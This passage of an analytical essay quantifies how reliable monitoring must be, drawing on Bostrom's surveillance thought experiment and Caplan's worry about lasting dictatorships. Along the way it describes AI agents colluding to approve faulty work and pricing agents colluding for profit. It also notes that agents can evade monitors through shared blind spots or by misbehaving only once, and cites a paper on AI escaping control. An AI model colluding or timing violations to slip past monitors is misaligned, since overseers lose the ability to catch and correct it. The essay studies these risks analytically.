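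Market design can remove the reason to collude. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faulty work, they wrongly approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. The fix was easy because the experiment had created the problem with a rule that nobody could follow. A fix is harder to find for pricing agents, whose reason to collude is the profit their owners want them to earn. Penalties may still work on those owners, since a company has money to lose and can't start again under a new name as easily as its software can.

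## How reliable would monitoring have to be?

Random inspections and penalties can work even when they miss many offences, because they only have to make offending a bad bet. That isn't enough when a single missed attempt would be a catastrophe. If a monitor misses a share *m* of attempts and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds follows the same rule as the chance of a leak from a group:

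$$1-(1-m)^n$$

If a monitor has a 1 percent chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts goes undetected is 63 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a miss rate of no more than about one in 10,000.

People or AI agents who have to escape notice repeatedly stay hidden only if the monitor misses them every time, which has a probability of *mⁿ*.

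| Miss rate | At least one of 100 attackers succeeds | An opposition group meets 10 times unnoticed | An AI agent breaks a rule 100 times unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 60% | 0.6% |

A government that wants to keep opposition small and divided can therefore manage with a monitor that misses 80 percent of meetings. About one group in nine escapes detection, which the government can tolerate as long as the groups can't join up. The government may still fall, as East Germany's did, when people who never belonged to a group come out to protest.

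The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each violation. Suppose a monitor can't recognise violations by half of the rule-breaking agents, and flags 10 percent of violations by the other half. It flags 5 percent of violations overall, as in the bottom row, but after 100 violations by each agent it has caught only half of the agents. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a blind spot. An agent that misbehaves only once, when it matters most, gives the monitor a single chance to catch it.

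False alarms also add up. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent tasks has a 63 percent chance of flagging an honest agent at least once in 100 tasks. If the operator waited for four flags before acting, and the monitor caught 5 percent of violations, the operator would identify 74 percent of agents that break the rule in all 100 tasks and wrongly accuse about 2 percent of honest ones. These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent.

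### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial, and some have been moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used such a bomb out of hatred, for revenge or extortion, because of delusions, or just to see what happened.

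His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

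The main difficulty is what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried to blow up a city and a monitor missed 1 percent of them, those it missed would destroy 80 cities. That would be horrifying, but it would reach his threshold for deaths only if the cities averaged 15 million inhabitants. If each of the 8,000 could instead start a pandemic that killed billions, a monitor that missed 1 percent of them would be useless. Keeping the chance of even one success to 1 percent would require a monitor that missed only about one attempt in 800,000.

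Bostrom uses a "high-tech panopticon" to illustrate what prevention might require. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" (the Orwellian names are deliberate) watches the footage and can question the wearer or send police or a drone.

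He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output, and savings from reduced crime might more than pay for it. The $140 is an affordable price, not an estimate of what the system would cost to build. He also argues that waiting for a clear danger may leave too little time to respond, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days and the system would take years to set up. A government might therefore build it in advance and leave it mostly unused.

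Bostrom concedes that the system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone more guarded and conventional. Even an unused system would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the data. He says the hypothesis is one reason for such surveillance, but he leaves the overall judgement open.

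Readers have often mistaken Bostrom's panopticon for a recommendation. In a discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an early reader took it as an extreme hypothetical but predicted that people would report it as a recommendation. One objection to a critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, was that it misrepresented Bostrom in this way, and its author accepted that some of the wording had been careless.

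### Would the panopticon catch someone who understood it?

Bostrom gives no figure for how many determined plotters the tags would miss. He says the number depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether officers can tell them from innocent behaviour.

False alarms might be manageable. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers worldwide would have 800,000 false alerts a day to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Officers may be able to settle most of these alerts quickly by asking the wearer to show what is on the table.

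Misses are a bigger problem. The proctoring software at Twente missed every student who tried to cheat, and most of the disguised malicious apps got past the malware detectors. The tag has some advantages over most monitors. It sees what people handle as well as what they say, and anyone who builds a weapon has to handle its parts. A plotter who fails also goes to prison, so he can't keep trying until something works, as a malware writer can. Neither the Twente test nor the malware test resembles a camera around someone's neck, so they can't give a miss rate for the panopticon, but they make a rate of one in 800,000 very hard to believe without a test in which capable people try to get past the tag.

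Bostrom mentions a version in which 100 random citizens watch each suspicious clip and forward it to the authorities if ten of them are worried. If each had only a 20 percent chance of recognising a real threat, and they judged independently, at least ten would recognise it 99.8 percent of the time. But they would all depend on the same camera and AI, and they couldn't vote on a clip that the AI never flagged.

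Someone must also act on the alert in time. If detection, review and response each work 99 percent of the time, about 3 percent of attacks still get through. A monitor can flag the right person without anyone calling the police, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge account at OpenAI.

### Can deterrence and other barriers make up for the misses?

Deterrence lowers the reliability a monitor needs because it reduces the number of attempts. If fear of capture cuts attempts from 100 to ten, a monitor that misses 1 percent of them leaves about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 63 percent. Bostrom replies that some people would attack even if they were certain to be caught. That must be true of some attackers, but his list of motives includes extortion, and extortionists have reason to fear capture because they want to be free to spend the money.

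He also replies that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so the number of successful attacks needed for devastation could be anything from one to a very large number. Suppose it lies between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, and that there would be about a million attacks without any intervention. Halving the number of attacks lowers it by 0.3 factors of ten, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. The range covers six factors of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3/6, or 5 percent. If the range covered three factors of ten, the risk would fall by 10 percent.

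The same reasoning weakens the case for an imperfect panopticon. Stopping 99 percent of attacks changes the number by a factor of 100, which removes a third of the risk in the wider range and two thirds in the narrower one. Stopping 90 percent changes it by a factor of 10 and removes only half as much risk.

Other barriers would help more if they were independent of the monitor. Three independent barriers that each let through 10 percent of attacks would together let through one in 1,000, and the chance that any of 100 attacks succeeded would again be about 10 percent. Bostrom accepts that restricting materials works against some threats, but not when the ingredients are everywhere. His thought experiment rules this barrier out by assuming that ingredients as common as glass and batteries are enough. Real nuclear weapons require material that is hard to make, and he notes that only nine states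 have them and that no other group is believed ever to have had one.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a related argument about advanced AI. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to escape human control and only a trigger is missing. The paper considers it implausible that society will avoid this state, given economic and strategic pressures, so it recommends several layers of safeguards that hold for as long as the system is in service. Here too, small risks add up over time, since safeguards with a 1 percent chance of failing each year have about a 10 percent chance of failing within ten years.

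### Could surveillance make a dictatorship last?

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about the opposite danger in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last long. Hitler's fell after less than 13 years, and Soviet and Chinese rule became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan asked whether this was inherent in such governments or a lucky accident.

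He thinks their survival depends on succession. Future leaders who see how people live in freer countries may lose faith in the system, but a government that shuts out foreign influences falls behind its rivals. He therefore most fears technology that solves the problem of succession, and a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists better surveillance, ways to control behaviour and longer lives for leaders among such technologies.

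Repeated risks add up for a dictatorship too. If leaders change every 20 years, a government has to get through 50 successions to last 1,000 years. To have even odds of lasting that long, the chance that each successor is a reformer can't exceed 1.4 percent. If leaders ruled for 100 years each, the limit would be nearly 7 percent. Choosing safe successors may therefore require a far more reliable monitor than containing the opposition does. Candidates for leadership have spent decades learning to sound loyal, so they are about as well adapted as anyone can be. 80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection could help such governments exclude people who aren't true believers, but it would have to work on these candidates.

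Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. On Econlib (2008), he called this guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over it. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, but it is judging the risk of such a government lasting forever.

He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating a world government. Bostrom shares some of this concern, since he says a captured world government might never permit an alternative. According to a review of their book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan also claims that totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. If he is right, a government that ran the panopticon might be good at suppressing a known weapon but slow to notice a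 new one.

### Is evasion a safeguard?

Mistakes in monitoring don't necessarily weaken a government, though if people can evade monitoring, perhaps no dictator can make it work well enough to rule forever. Caplan agreed, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, that the Thought Police in Orwell's *1984* are implausibly efficient, and noted that real totalitarian governments persecute many of their own loyal followers. But the KGB once silenced a dissident newsletter by threatening to arrest people who hadn't produced it.

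The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, points out that technology also gives rebels new tools, such as encrypted messages. He thinks either side could end up with the advantage. In Bostrom's panopticon, encryption wouldn't help rebels, because the tag would record what people typed and read.

Evasion also has a limit that better tools can't remove. People who hide their opposition perfectly hide it from possible allies too, and on Kuran's account many will join a protest only after they see others doing so. A mass movement therefore can't stay hidden until the end, as an attacker can. This may be another reason Chinese internet users can keep evading the censors while face recognition still seems to dampen surges of unrest.

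More recent work suggests that AI could help dictators even without perfect detection. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that the results feed into predictive policing, which lets governments repress people before they act. Even poor predictions could serve a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people. The paper adds that surveillance is expanding outside authoritarian countries, with an international market supplying the technology.

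The saving in labour may matter more, because a dictator who needs fewer people to watch the population depends on fewer people who might refuse. East Germany's security forces had the means to clear the streets in 1989 and didn't use them. A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile warns that autonomous weapons could let one person control entire armies, which would remove the safeguard of human refusal however well people evade surveillance.

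A simple comparison shows how evasion affects the choice between the two dangers. Let *v* be the chance that a black ball would devastate civilisation, *r* the share of that risk that universal surveillance would remove, and *t* the amount by which it would raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad and nothing else matters, surveillance is worth having only if

$$vr > t$$

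Suppose *v* is 10 percent and the system stops 99 percent of attacks, which removes a third of the risk in the wider range above. The system is then worthwhile only if *t*, the chance of a lasting dictatorship that it adds, is less than about 3.3 percentage points. If determined attackers can evade it half the time, *r*, the share of risk removed, falls to about 5 percent and the limit on *t* falls to half a percentage point. Evasion does little to reduce *t* itself, because a government can control most people without catching the best evaders, so evasion weakens Bostrom's argument more than Caplan's.

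Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might lower *t* by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. That's possible, but the safeguards would have to survive every later government. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key materials, monitoring scientists in certain labs and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These would affect far fewer people and so be much less useful to a dictator, but he warns that they would cover only some of the dangers and might not work for long.
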